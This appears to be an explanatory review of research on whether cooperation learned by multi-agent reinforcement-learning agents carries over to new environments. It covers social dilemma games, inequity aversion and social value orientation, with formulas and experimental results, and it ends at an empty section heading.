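# Whether cooperation learned by reinforcement-learning agents carries over to new environments

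## What it means for learned cooperation to carry over

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time and produces a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions from observations. Researchers also train groups of agents together, sometimes in games where what benefits one agent hurts the group. They have several methods for getting such agents to cooperate, but they usually test a method in the same game they trained in. Those tests don't show whether the cooperation survives on a different map, with different partners, under different payoffs or in another game.

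Learning alongside other learners is harder than learning alone. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes one difficulty, non-stationarity. Each agent's surroundings include other agents whose behavior changes as they learn, so an action that earned a high reward early in training may stop doing so later. Conflicting incentives are another difficulty. Suppose every member of a football team wants to win but also earns a bonus for each goal they score. A player who would otherwise have passed may now shoot. Du and colleagues call such games mixed-motive. The conflict is sharper in a social dilemma, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate.

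### Selfish learners in Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran the experiments that later work in this field took as a model. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, they trained pairs of purely selfish agents in two small grid worlds, using no special method for producing cooperation, and observed what the agents learned.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple reappears after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a lone one.

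In Gathering, the researchers varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a hit player sat out. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or absences were long, and much less if apples were plentiful or absences were short. In Wolfpack, the researchers varied the bonus for a joint capture and the radius within which a second wolf shared in it. Raising either led to more joint hunting. Some wolves met first and hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for the partner to arrive.

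In every setting, the agents used the same learning rule and were indifferent to each other's reward. Peaceful behavior on a map with plentiful apples is therefore weak evidence about how the same kind of learner will behave where apples are scarce. Leibo and colleagues trained new agents for each setting, so their finding is about a training method and doesn't show how an agent trained with plentiful apples would behave if moved to a map with few.

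### Greed and fear in the matrix games

Game theorists usually study social dilemmas in a much simpler form, the matrix game, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S.

In Leibo and colleagues' formulation, the game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of two further conditions, greed or fear, holds. Greed (T > R) means that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Fear (P > S) means that defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than being exploited by one. The three standard games differ in which of these two conditions they meet.

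| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |

A player who is sure that the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect in the Stag Hunt, but does in Chicken. This matters for transfer because an agent that learned to cooperate in a Stag Hunt has had no practice at resisting the temptation to defect against a cooperative partner. Raising T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 3 to 5 introduces that temptation and turns the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if nothing else about the game changes.

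### Dilemmas played out over time

Cooperation is a single move in a matrix game, but no single action in Gathering counts as cooperation. Agents step, turn and shoot, and they can be more or less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a game played over many steps together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. To sort policies into these sets, the researcher picks a measure of behavior, such as how often an agent fires, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

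The researchers estimated the payoffs T, R, P and S for each version of the game by playing the trained policies against each other in every combination and averaging the rewards. When Gathering was a dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival, and fear from the danger of being removed. Mutual aggression earned an agent more reward than being the only victim, because two aggressors tended to take turns tagging each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack produced all three standard games, depending on the bonus and the radius. The procedure placed trained policies in settings other than their own to estimate payoffs, but it did not test whether peaceful policies remained peaceful there.

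Although both games can reduce to the same matrix, they respond differently to a change in the learner. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection became more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack. They attribute the difference to which behavior is harder to learn. Defecting is harder in Gathering, because it requires hitting a moving rival, whereas picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone, since a lone wolf can ignore its partner.

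In both games, agents defected more when they had a higher discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards. At the researchers' default of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. In Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the agent can harvest undisturbed, so patience can favor defection even though people tend to associate it with cooperation. Agents in both games defected less when they had a larger store of past experience to learn from (a million steps instead of 100,000).

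The network-size result is a problem for carrying a training method from one dilemma to another. Even when two games have the same values of T, R, P and S, a more capable learner can cooperate more in one but not in the other. Comparing payoffs is necessary before expecting transfer, but it doesn't account for how hard each behavior is to learn.

### More than two players: the Schelling diagram

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with five players, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a Schelling diagram, named for the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what one player would earn by cooperating or by defecting, given how many of the others cooperate. $R_c(\ell)$ is the average payoff to cooperators when $\ell$ players in total cooperate, and $R_d(\ell)$ is the average payoff to defectors. The diagram plots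 $R_c(\ell+1)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ against the number $\ell$ of *other* cooperators. The first curve uses $\ell+1$ because the player's own cooperation adds one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table makes a two-point diagram. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4. The defection curve lies above the cooperation curve at both points, so defecting always earns more. In larger games, fear means that the defection curve is above the cooperation curve on the left, where few others cooperate, and greed means that it is above on the right. Du and colleagues also use the diagram to find the minimum viable coalition, which is the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected. A game with a large minimum viable coalition generally takes more coordination to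 solve.

Drawing the diagram's curves for a simulated world requires players that cooperate and players that defect. Hughes and colleagues produced them by altering the game, for instance by removing some players' ability to do the cooperative task. The measured curves therefore depend on the policies chosen.

### Cleanup, Harvest and HarvestPatch

Two games used by Hughes and colleagues recur throughout this literature, each with five players who earn 1 point per apple. In Cleanup, the players must provide a public good by keeping a river clean. Apples grow in a separate field, but only if the river is clean enough, and waste keeps appearing until it covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until somebody leaves the field and cleans. Cleaning earns no points, so once others are doing it, a selfish player does best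 by staying in the field and collecting apples.

In Harvest, the players must avoid depleting a commons, because an apple regrows only if other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the chance of regrowth per step is 5% with three or more apples within a distance of 2, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. If the players strip an area bare, no apples grow there for the rest of the episode. Cooperating means leaving apples unpicked, which lowers a player's immediate reward but benefits everyone later. In both games, a player can also give up 1 point to fine another player 50.

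HarvestPatch makes it easier to see when an agent is tempted to overharvest. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) placed apples in separate patches, far enough apart that apples in one patch don't help those in another regrow. Taking the last apple in a patch, which they call an "endangered" apple, permanently destroys that patch, however many apples remain elsewhere. A group that never eats endangered apples can harvest indefinitely.

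Environments with the same name can have different rules, which matters when comparing results. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam in Cleanup costs a point, and a fined player also leaves the game for 25 steps. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), HarvestPatch has six players, and its beam temporarily removes the target instead of fining it 50 points.

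More recent diagrams show that the two basic games also tempt players to defect in different ways. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such environments, plotted the curves using agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In their version of Cleanup, the motive for defecting was greed. At least three players had to clean before apples would grow, and once enough did, a player did better by free riding. In their versions of Harvest, the motive was fear. A player did better by holding back if everyone else did too, but not if some of the others defected.

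### What is carried over, and what changes

"Transfer" can refer to three things in these experiments. In policy transfer, the researcher freezes a trained agent's network weights and places the agent in an environment it did not train in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this zero-shot policy transfer, because the agent gets no further training there. It may still adjust within an episode if its network has a memory. In transfer learning and meta-learning, the agent typically gets several episodes to adapt, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

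In reward-rule transfer, designers reuse a reward formula with new agents. They add an intrinsic reward, such as a penalty for earning more than others, to the game's own reward and train agents with it in a first game. They then train different agents from scratch with the same formula in a second game. This is transfer in a broad sense of the word. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists reward shaping among the forms of knowledge that can be transferred between tasks. Success shows that the formula is useful in both games, but not how an agent trained in the first would behave in the second.

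Even a simple reward-sharing formula may need a new setting in each game. Guo and colleagues trained agents that gave part of each reward to the other players, and looked for the least sharing that came within 5% of the best result. On a scale from 0 (each agent keeps its own rewards) to 1 (all rewards count equally), a game about mining ore needed 0.25, Cleanup 0.5 and an open-field Harvest 1. Full sharing in Cleanup produced only a little over half the return of the best setting. A rule tuned on Harvest would therefore have transferred to Cleanup in the sense that agents still did far better than selfish ones, who earned nothing, but they would have missed much of the possible gain.

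Method transfer is an even looser form of carrying over. The researcher repeats a training procedure in the new environment, but the agents and the details of their rewards may differ. For example, the procedure might be to train each agent with many varied partners.

The kind of change between the two environments matters just as much. A new layout rearranges walls, rivers or apples. New partners behave in ways the agent has not met. New payoffs change T, R, P or S, and a new game changes what counts as cooperation. Kirk and colleagues use a related scheme for single agents, in which the starting states, dynamics, observations or rewards can vary. Of the 55 environments they catalogued, 42 varied the starting states, only 20 varied the rewards, and none varied the rewards alone. They left out variation in the other players because they considered it a separate problem with its own methods.

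Some of these changes are more demanding than others, and a small change can have a large effect. In the open-field version of Harvest, Guo and colleagues found that a single defector badly damaged everyone's returns. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, it took more than one defector to do that. The apples grew by the same rules, but the new layout changed the dilemma. A change in payoffs raises a different problem, because a frozen policy can respond only to what it observes. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the new reward. For new partners, Du and colleagues' standard is that an agent should cooperate with strangers who reciprocate and resist those who exploit it.

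Moving a policy from one game to another may not be possible without redesign. The agents of McKee and colleagues had eight actions in HarvestPatch and nine in Cleanup, where they could also clean. A network trained in HarvestPatch has no output for cleaning, which cooperation in Cleanup requires.

### Why a high score is not enough

The obvious test of transfer, adding up agents' rewards in the new game, can mislead. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), an early study of the commons game behind Harvest, shows how. Its twelve selfish agents could tag each other out for 25 steps. At first the agents wandered about and the apples stayed plentiful. From around episode 900 they harvested so well that they wiped out the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half of what they had gathered when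 acting at random. From about episode 1,500 the group's total recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level, with apples lasting through the whole episode.

The group achieved a high total score because the agents had learned to shoot, or "tag", each other. Tagging kept several players out of the game at any given time, so fewer were left to harvest and the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled tagging, the agents used the commons much less sustainably. The group's score alone does not distinguish this outcome from one in which all twelve players hold back.

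Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single number can describe such a group, and they proposed four measures: efficiency (total reward), equality (how evenly the players share it), sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, rewards arrive) and peace (the share of time players spend untagged). In their experiment, the falling peace score revealed the conflict.

A score can also rise because the new game is easier. On Gathering's richest maps, apples return faster than one player can collect them, so even selfish agents have no motive to attack, and good results there are not evidence of cooperation. Comparing training and test scores doesn't rule this out. Kirk and colleagues point out that the gap between the two is zero for an agent that acts at random in both, and that it can also vanish because the test is easier. An individual's score is even weaker evidence, since wherever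 greed is present, a free rider among cooperators earns more than they do.

It helps to count cooperative acts directly. Guo and colleagues count river tiles cleaned in Cleanup and apples left standing in Harvest. But the Harvest count can mislead. Some of their agents, rewarded for what others earned, left apples for the others to pick, which kept the count high while the group's return fell. By this count, an agent that never picked an apple would appear highly cooperative. A convincing test of transfer therefore needs to measure both rewards and behavior, in a game that is still a dilemma after the change. An experimenter who measured only rewards could easily miss goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains skilled in the new setting but stops pursuing the goal its designers intended.

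## Inequity-averse agents in a public goods game and a commons game

Hughes and colleagues tested a reward rule from economics in Cleanup and Harvest. They trained separate agents with the rule in each game and moved none between games, so the experiment tests whether the rule carries over. One of the rule's two parts solved Cleanup but helped only a little in Harvest, while the other sustained Harvest but did not help in Cleanup.

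The rule is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed it to explain why people in laboratory games share and punish free riders under some conditions but act selfishly under others. In their model, a player $i$ with payoff $x_i$ in a group of $n$ has the utility

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0).$$

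The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the player loses from earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and $\beta$ sets how much the player loses from earning more (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues informally call the two terms envy and guilt.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and has $\beta = 0.5$ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At $\beta = 1$, the same player would be willing to throw a dollar away to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. A player who is behind and has $\alpha = 4$ is willing to give up a dollar if that costs the other player $1.25.

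In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, guilt reduces the payoff from exploiting a cooperator to $4 - 4\beta$. This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when $\beta$ exceeds 0.25, so enough guilt removes greed. Fear remains, and envy increases it, because the exploited player gets $-4\alpha$ instead of 0. With $\beta$ above 0.25, the game is therefore a Stag Hunt, in which the best move depends on what the partner does.

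Whether a group cooperates also depends on who is in it. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equity. Under other conditions, a few inequity-averse players give a selfish majority a reason to contribute. So the same preferences can support cooperation in one environment and not in another, even when players are fully rational and have nothing to learn.

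### A version for games played over time

The original formula compares final payoffs, but in Cleanup one agent may eat an apple at step 40 and another at step 45. A comparison at each single step would put them ahead and behind by turns. Hughes and colleagues therefore give every agent $j$ a running total of its rewards that fades with time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t.$$

Here $r_j^t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, a later study of the same rule, used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, at which an apple counts for half after six steps. The agent then learns from

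$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t-e_i^t,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t-e_j^t,0).$$

The first term is the extrinsic reward and the other two are intrinsic. Each agent also observes every agent's smoothed reward at every step. Players in another environment may not have this information.

Hughes and colleagues found their strongest results at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. In a group of five, an $\alpha$ of 5 means that each point of another player's lead reduces the agent's reward by 1.25 points at every step while the lead lasts. Envy leads to punishment because giving up 1 point to fine the leader 50 can then be worthwhile.

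They checked the formula in three small games modeled on laboratory experiments. Each game had two agents in separate rooms and a button that changed how many apples the other agent had. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button in any of the games, and did not. Guilt-like agents pressed it when it gave the other agent extra apples, and also when it gave away their own. Envy-like agents pressed it when it destroyed a richer neighbor's apples, although they gained nothing from it.

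### Opposite results in Cleanup and Harvest

For the main experiments, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents, each learning independently, with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). In this algorithm, a network learns to estimate future reward, and the agent becomes more likely to take actions that turn out better than the estimate. All the agents could fire the fining beam, and they lost no reward if it missed. The researchers tested the two aversions separately and varied how many of the five agents had them. Purely selfish A3C agents failed to reach good group outcomes in either game.

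When five guilt-like agents played Cleanup together, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples than selfish agents did. This result required a large proportion of guilt-like agents. Envy-like agents cooperated no more than selfish ones.

In Harvest, five guilt-like agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Envy had a much larger effect. A single envy-like agent among four selfish ones made the harvest sustainable by fining the others when they took too much. The group ate many more apples than a selfish group but lost much of the gain to fines, since each fine that lands destroys 51 points between the two players, the value of 51 apples. The group's total reward therefore understates how well the agents preserved the apples, whereas a total can overstate cooperation when a game gets easier.

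Hughes and colleagues call the success of inequity aversion "task-conditional". They also describe their guilt-like agents as quite exploitable, citing the need for a nearly uniform group. A guilt-like agent gives up reward when it is ahead, and guilt gives it no motive to fine free riders, although it can. One conference reviewer of the paper asked whether guilt might be a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the agents in an environment. Another doubted that the experiments showed a benefit beyond "selected games in selected settings", but adjusted the score after the authors replied.

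### Why each aversion suited one game

The two games require different kinds of cooperation. In Cleanup, agents cooperate by taking action, and guilt rewards this directly. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat, and agents learn this quickly by trial and error. Envy doesn't reward cleaning in this way. An envious agent can fine a free rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

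In Harvest, cooperating means holding back from collecting apples. According to Hughes and colleagues, guilt is a noisy signal of when to do so, because which agent is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. Agents learn restraint better from fines, because they are fined when and where they overharvest.

Timing is central to the researchers' explanation. An agent that strips an area bare gets its apples immediately, while the loss comes later, mixed with the effects of everything all five agents have done in the meantime. Learning algorithms perform poorly over long delays at working out which earlier action caused a later outcome, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Inequity aversion shortens the delay, because a guilt-like agent loses reward as soon as it pulls ahead, and an envy-like agent has a motive to fine others while they are taking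 too much. When the researchers tested this by delivering the intrinsic reward late, the benefit disappeared both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest.

This is the best-supported part of the explanation, because the researchers changed the timing and the effect went away. It also suggests a limit, and Hughes and colleagues apply the explanation only to intertemporal dilemmas, in which selfish behavior is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. In Gathering, shooting a rival is rewarded only later, so a penalty for being ahead would also arrive late.

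An appendix adds an argument about how cooperation gets started. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, $c$, and that $x$ of the $N$ players cooperate. The average payoff is $d - (d-c)x/N$. Guilt reduces a defector's payoff in proportion to its lead over this average:

$$\tilde{D} = d - \beta(d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

A cooperator's payoff is below average, so guilt leaves it at $c$. If nobody cooperates, all defectors have equal payoffs and incur no penalty. The penalty grows with the number of cooperators, and cooperating gives the higher payoff once $\beta x/N$ exceeds 1. Guilt can therefore stabilize existing cooperation but can't start it. Taken literally, this condition requires a $\beta$ above 1, far from the 0.05 that worked best. But the algebra covers only one comparison, while the smoothed version penalizes an agent for the same apple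 over many steps, so the penalties add up even with a small coefficient.

Envy works from the other end. A cooperator trails the average by $(d-c)(1-x/N)$, and envy makes that gap painful. Hughes and colleagues assume that the resulting fines hurt defectors more than envy hurts cooperators:

$$\tilde{C} = c - a_C(d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right), \qquad \tilde{D} = d - a_D(d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right), \qquad a_D > a_C.$$

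Both penalties are largest when nobody cooperates. If $a_D$ exceeds $a_C$ by more than 1, the first few cooperators do better than the defectors around them, which fits the finding that a single envious agent can be enough for cooperation. The paper gives two reasons for assuming that fines fall mainly on defectors. First, avoiding a punisher may itself be cooperative, since an agent that does so in Harvest leaves apples unpicked. Second, punishers avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation.

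Whether each aversion helps therefore depends on how agents behave at the start. Hughes and colleagues argue that the earliest behavior agents learn in Cleanup produces several cooperators, so agents who earn more than those cooperators can feel guilty. In Harvest, they argue, agents first learn to take too much, which gives an envious agent somebody to punish. The algebra doesn't establish this order of learning, and they offered it to explain results they already had. If they are right, a map or learning algorithm that changed what agents learn first should also change which aversion helps, but they did not test this.

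### The same formula with other learners and groups

Demir and colleagues later trained new agents with the same formula in two other settings, and the coefficients they chose partly support the split. One setting was Harvest with ten agents and a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. The other was Coins, where each of two agents has a color. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. After searching for the best coefficients, the researchers settled on $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.05$ for Harvest and on $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for Coins, so the envy coefficient $\alpha$ is sixty times as large in Harvest. With these coefficients, inequity-averse agents outperformed selfish ones in both games, as long as all agents were alike.

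Inequity-averse agents were much less successful when some agents earned more per apple than others. Demir and colleagues gave five Harvest agents 0.5 points per apple and the other five 1.5. The low earners fell behind however they behaved, and the envy penalty became so heavy that they stopped moving. The high earners then collected the remaining apples. The formula penalizes any gap in reward as if unfair behavior had caused it, but here most of the gap came from the rules of the game. Demir and colleagues got better results by measuring each agent's smoothed reward against the lowest and highest values that the same agent had reached. Their version also relied on local information about others' rewards and on a separate weight for each type of agent. They set these weights by hand in each game.

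Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, ran a broader retest of the formula in agents that learn with PPO (proximal policy optimization), another standard algorithm. They retuned the formula for each game and group size. The games were Cleanup, Harvest and Escape Room. In the five-player version of Escape Room, three agents must pull a lever at the same step, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to everyone standing at it. The best possible total is 17. Agents could see the whole map, and the beam carried the same penalties as in the original experiments.

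They also tested a modified version in which agents estimate what others earn instead of observing it. These agents count the reward that another agent can soon expect as well as what it has already received. The table gives the group's average total reward per episode over eight training runs.

| Game and group size | Selfish agents | Inequity aversion | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 5 agents | −0.3 | 17 | 17 |
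| Cleanup, 3 agents | 373 | 820 | 664 |
| Cleanup, 5 agents | 248 | 964 | 1,353 |
| Cleanup, 7 agents | 313 | 345 | 1,006 |
| Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | −1,935 | 271 |

The formula worked in Escape Room and in Cleanup with three or five agents. Tuning set the envy coefficient to zero in both games, at least for the group sizes whose settings Mohamed and colleagues list. This agrees with the original finding that envy doesn't help to provide a public good. The guilt term did help, but it needed very different coefficients in the two games, 1 in Escape Room and 0.03 in Cleanup. With seven agents in Cleanup, the group did hardly better than a selfish one even after retuning.

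The agents failed in Harvest. Their average total was below zero, and only fines can push it that low. The 95% interval around the average is ±4,576, which would result if one of the eight runs lost about 15,000 points and the other seven earned almost nothing. That fits Mohamed and colleagues' description of agents that almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. When every agent is averse to being behind, a fine can put its target behind and give that agent a reason to fire back. The groups differed from the original ones in size, learning algorithm and field of view, so the result doesn't refute the original finding, but it does mean that envy can't be relied on to sustain a commons, even after retuning.

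Mohamed and colleagues also suggest why guilt helps less than it could in Cleanup. Smoothed rewards count only what an agent has already received. An agent that has just eaten an apple therefore appears far ahead of one that has just cleaned, although apples are about to grow for the cleaner too. When the researchers made guilt strong, agents stopped eating and the group harvested nothing, so the tuned penalty was weak. A modified version corrects the comparison by also counting expected reward. With five agents, it raised the poorest agent's return from 96 to 252, and each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning. The researchers did not test this mechanism directly.

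The correction failed in Cleanup when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window around themselves. Mohamed and colleagues retrained and retuned the modified version for this setting, but it earned nothing. Agents that observed the others' true rewards collected 573 apples without the expected rewards and none with them. An agent misjudges what another can expect when the other's window shows a part of the map that the first agent has not learned to judge from that position. If the first agent is averse to being ahead, it then reacts to a lead that doesn't exist. A reward rule can therefore fail to carry over to a setting with the same map, payoffs and players if the agents' view changes.

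### Combining altruism with fairness

Inequity aversion puts no value on another player's gain as such. An agent can reduce an uncomfortable gap by destroying apples as well as by growing them. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper with a 2022 conference header that appeared online in July 2026, try to avoid this by combining concern for others' rewards with concern for equality. For two players with positive returns, their utility is

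$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is instead the weight on the agent's own return, so a lower value means more altruism. The exponent $\rho$ controls fairness. At $\rho = 1$ the utility is a plain weighted sum, and lower values penalize inequality more. With equal weights, returns of 9 and 1 give a utility of 5 at $\rho = 1$, the same as returns of 5 and 5. At $\rho = 0.5$ the unequal pair gives only 4. Returns are counted from the current step onward, so an agent that has just cleaned gets credit for future apples.

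Wei and colleagues trained new pairs of agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, so this is also a test of reward-rule transfer. They used the same altruism setting, $\alpha = 0.3$, in both games but chose the fairness setting $\rho$ separately, 0.2 for Cleanup and 0.6 for Harvest. A single value of $\rho$ might have worked nearly as well, because in a separate Harvest test with five agents, changing $\rho$ anywhere between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. Fairness mattered more in Cleanup, where a lower $\rho$ led the agents to share the rewards and the cleaning more evenly. The total amount of cleaning stayed about the same when $\rho$ was lowered, but it increased with altruism.

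The main Cleanup experiment was harder than the standard game because the cleaning beam failed half the time. Over ten training runs, pairs with the combined preference earned about 310 points per 1,000-step episode. Pairs trained on their average reward earned 180, inequity-averse pairs 140 and selfish pairs 120. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs with the combined preference, two with inequity aversion and none with the other two methods. The combined preference had a smaller advantage in the standard game, where the beam is reliable. It produced two cleaners in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

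In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned about 720 points per episode, compared with 580 for agents trained on their average reward, 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. They also kept apples growing to the end of the episode, whereas selfish and inequity-averse pairs had nearly exhausted them by then. Wei and colleagues trained each method with only one random seed in this game, so the evidence for the exact ranking is weak. Still, inequity-averse agents did worse than selfish ones in a commons game, as Mohamed and colleagues also found.

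Pairs are also an easy case. With one partner, an agent's restraint does much to preserve the apples, and no third player can take what the two leave. Wei and colleagues note that their agents rarely punish free riders and that all agents in a group had the same preference. They did not test whether a selfish partner could exploit an agent with the combined preference, a weakness that Hughes and colleagues found in guilt.

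## Agents given a social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) gives an agent a preferred split of reward between itself and others, not necessarily an equal one. Researchers write the split as an angle, from 0° (only the agent's own reward counts) to 90° (only the others' reward counts). SVO has produced cooperation in Cleanup, HarvestPatch and several smaller games, a better record than that of inequity aversion. In most of these experiments, though, researchers trained new agents and retuned SVO for each game. When they tested frozen policies, they mainly changed the partners and kept the game the same.

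### From given payoffs to effective payoffs

Psychologists developed social value orientation (SVO) to describe how much weight people give to other people's outcomes. McKee and colleagues, who gave SVO to reinforcement-learning agents in 2020, connect it with interdependence theory, an account of cooperation by the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. In this theory, the rules of a game define a "given matrix" of payoffs. Each player uses their own preferences to transform it into an "effective matrix" of what each outcome is worth to them, and acts on the effective matrix.

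In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist who values each outcome at whatever the partner receives always does better by cooperating. If the partner cooperates, the altruist values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 0. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 1. This transformation of the payoffs removes both greed and fear, whereas guilt removes only greed.

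The angle comes from a graph with a player's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis. It is measured from the horizontal axis to a line drawn from the origin to the player's point, so equal rewards give 45°. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the usual cut-offs for people. Those above 57.15° count as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, and those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists. Those below −12.04° are competitive and will give up some of their own reward to keep reward from others.

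### Two formulas for the same angle

McKee and colleagues' original formula penalizes an agent when the observed angle differs from its target:

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\bigr|.$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agents smooth rewards over time, as inequity-averse agents do. If an agent earns 3 while the others average 1, the observed angle is about 18°, which is about 27° from a target of 45°.

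The observed angle depends only on the ratio of rewards. It is 45° whether everybody in a group earns 1 or everybody earns 100, so an agent with a target of 45° has no intrinsic reason to prefer the higher rewards. A target of 0° corresponds to a split that leaves the others with nothing, so an agent with that target incurs a penalty whenever they earn anything and is not purely selfish.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, introduced a linear formula that avoids both oddities:

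$$U_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta.$$

Under the linear formula, an agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs its own reward and the others' average equally, and one at 90° ignores its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agent prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does once $\theta$ exceeds about 18° ($\tan\theta = 1/3$), though this threshold depends on the payoffs. The linear formula has no $w$ to tune and does not reward equality. At 45°, it scores rewards of 3 and 1 the same as 2 and 2, whereas the penalty formula scores the equal split higher if $w$ is large enough. Two experiments that both use "SVO at 45°" can therefore give their agents different goals if they use different formulas.

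McKee, Bai and Fiske used the linear formula in Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's color costs that player 2 points. Agents at 0° took coins of both colors, and the pair's total return stayed around zero. Agents at 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers then had people play with the trained agents, which tests policy transfer to new partners in the same game. Across three studies with 501 participants, people rated the 45° agents as much warmer, and preferred them as partners in the two studies that asked for comparisons. Some participants also took advantage of the 45° agents. One admitted to stealing an agent's coins "because it was easy" and felt bad about it. The agents had trained only against copies of themselves, so the 45° agents had little practice with a partner who kept taking their coins.

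### Uniform and mixed populations in HarvestPatch and Cleanup

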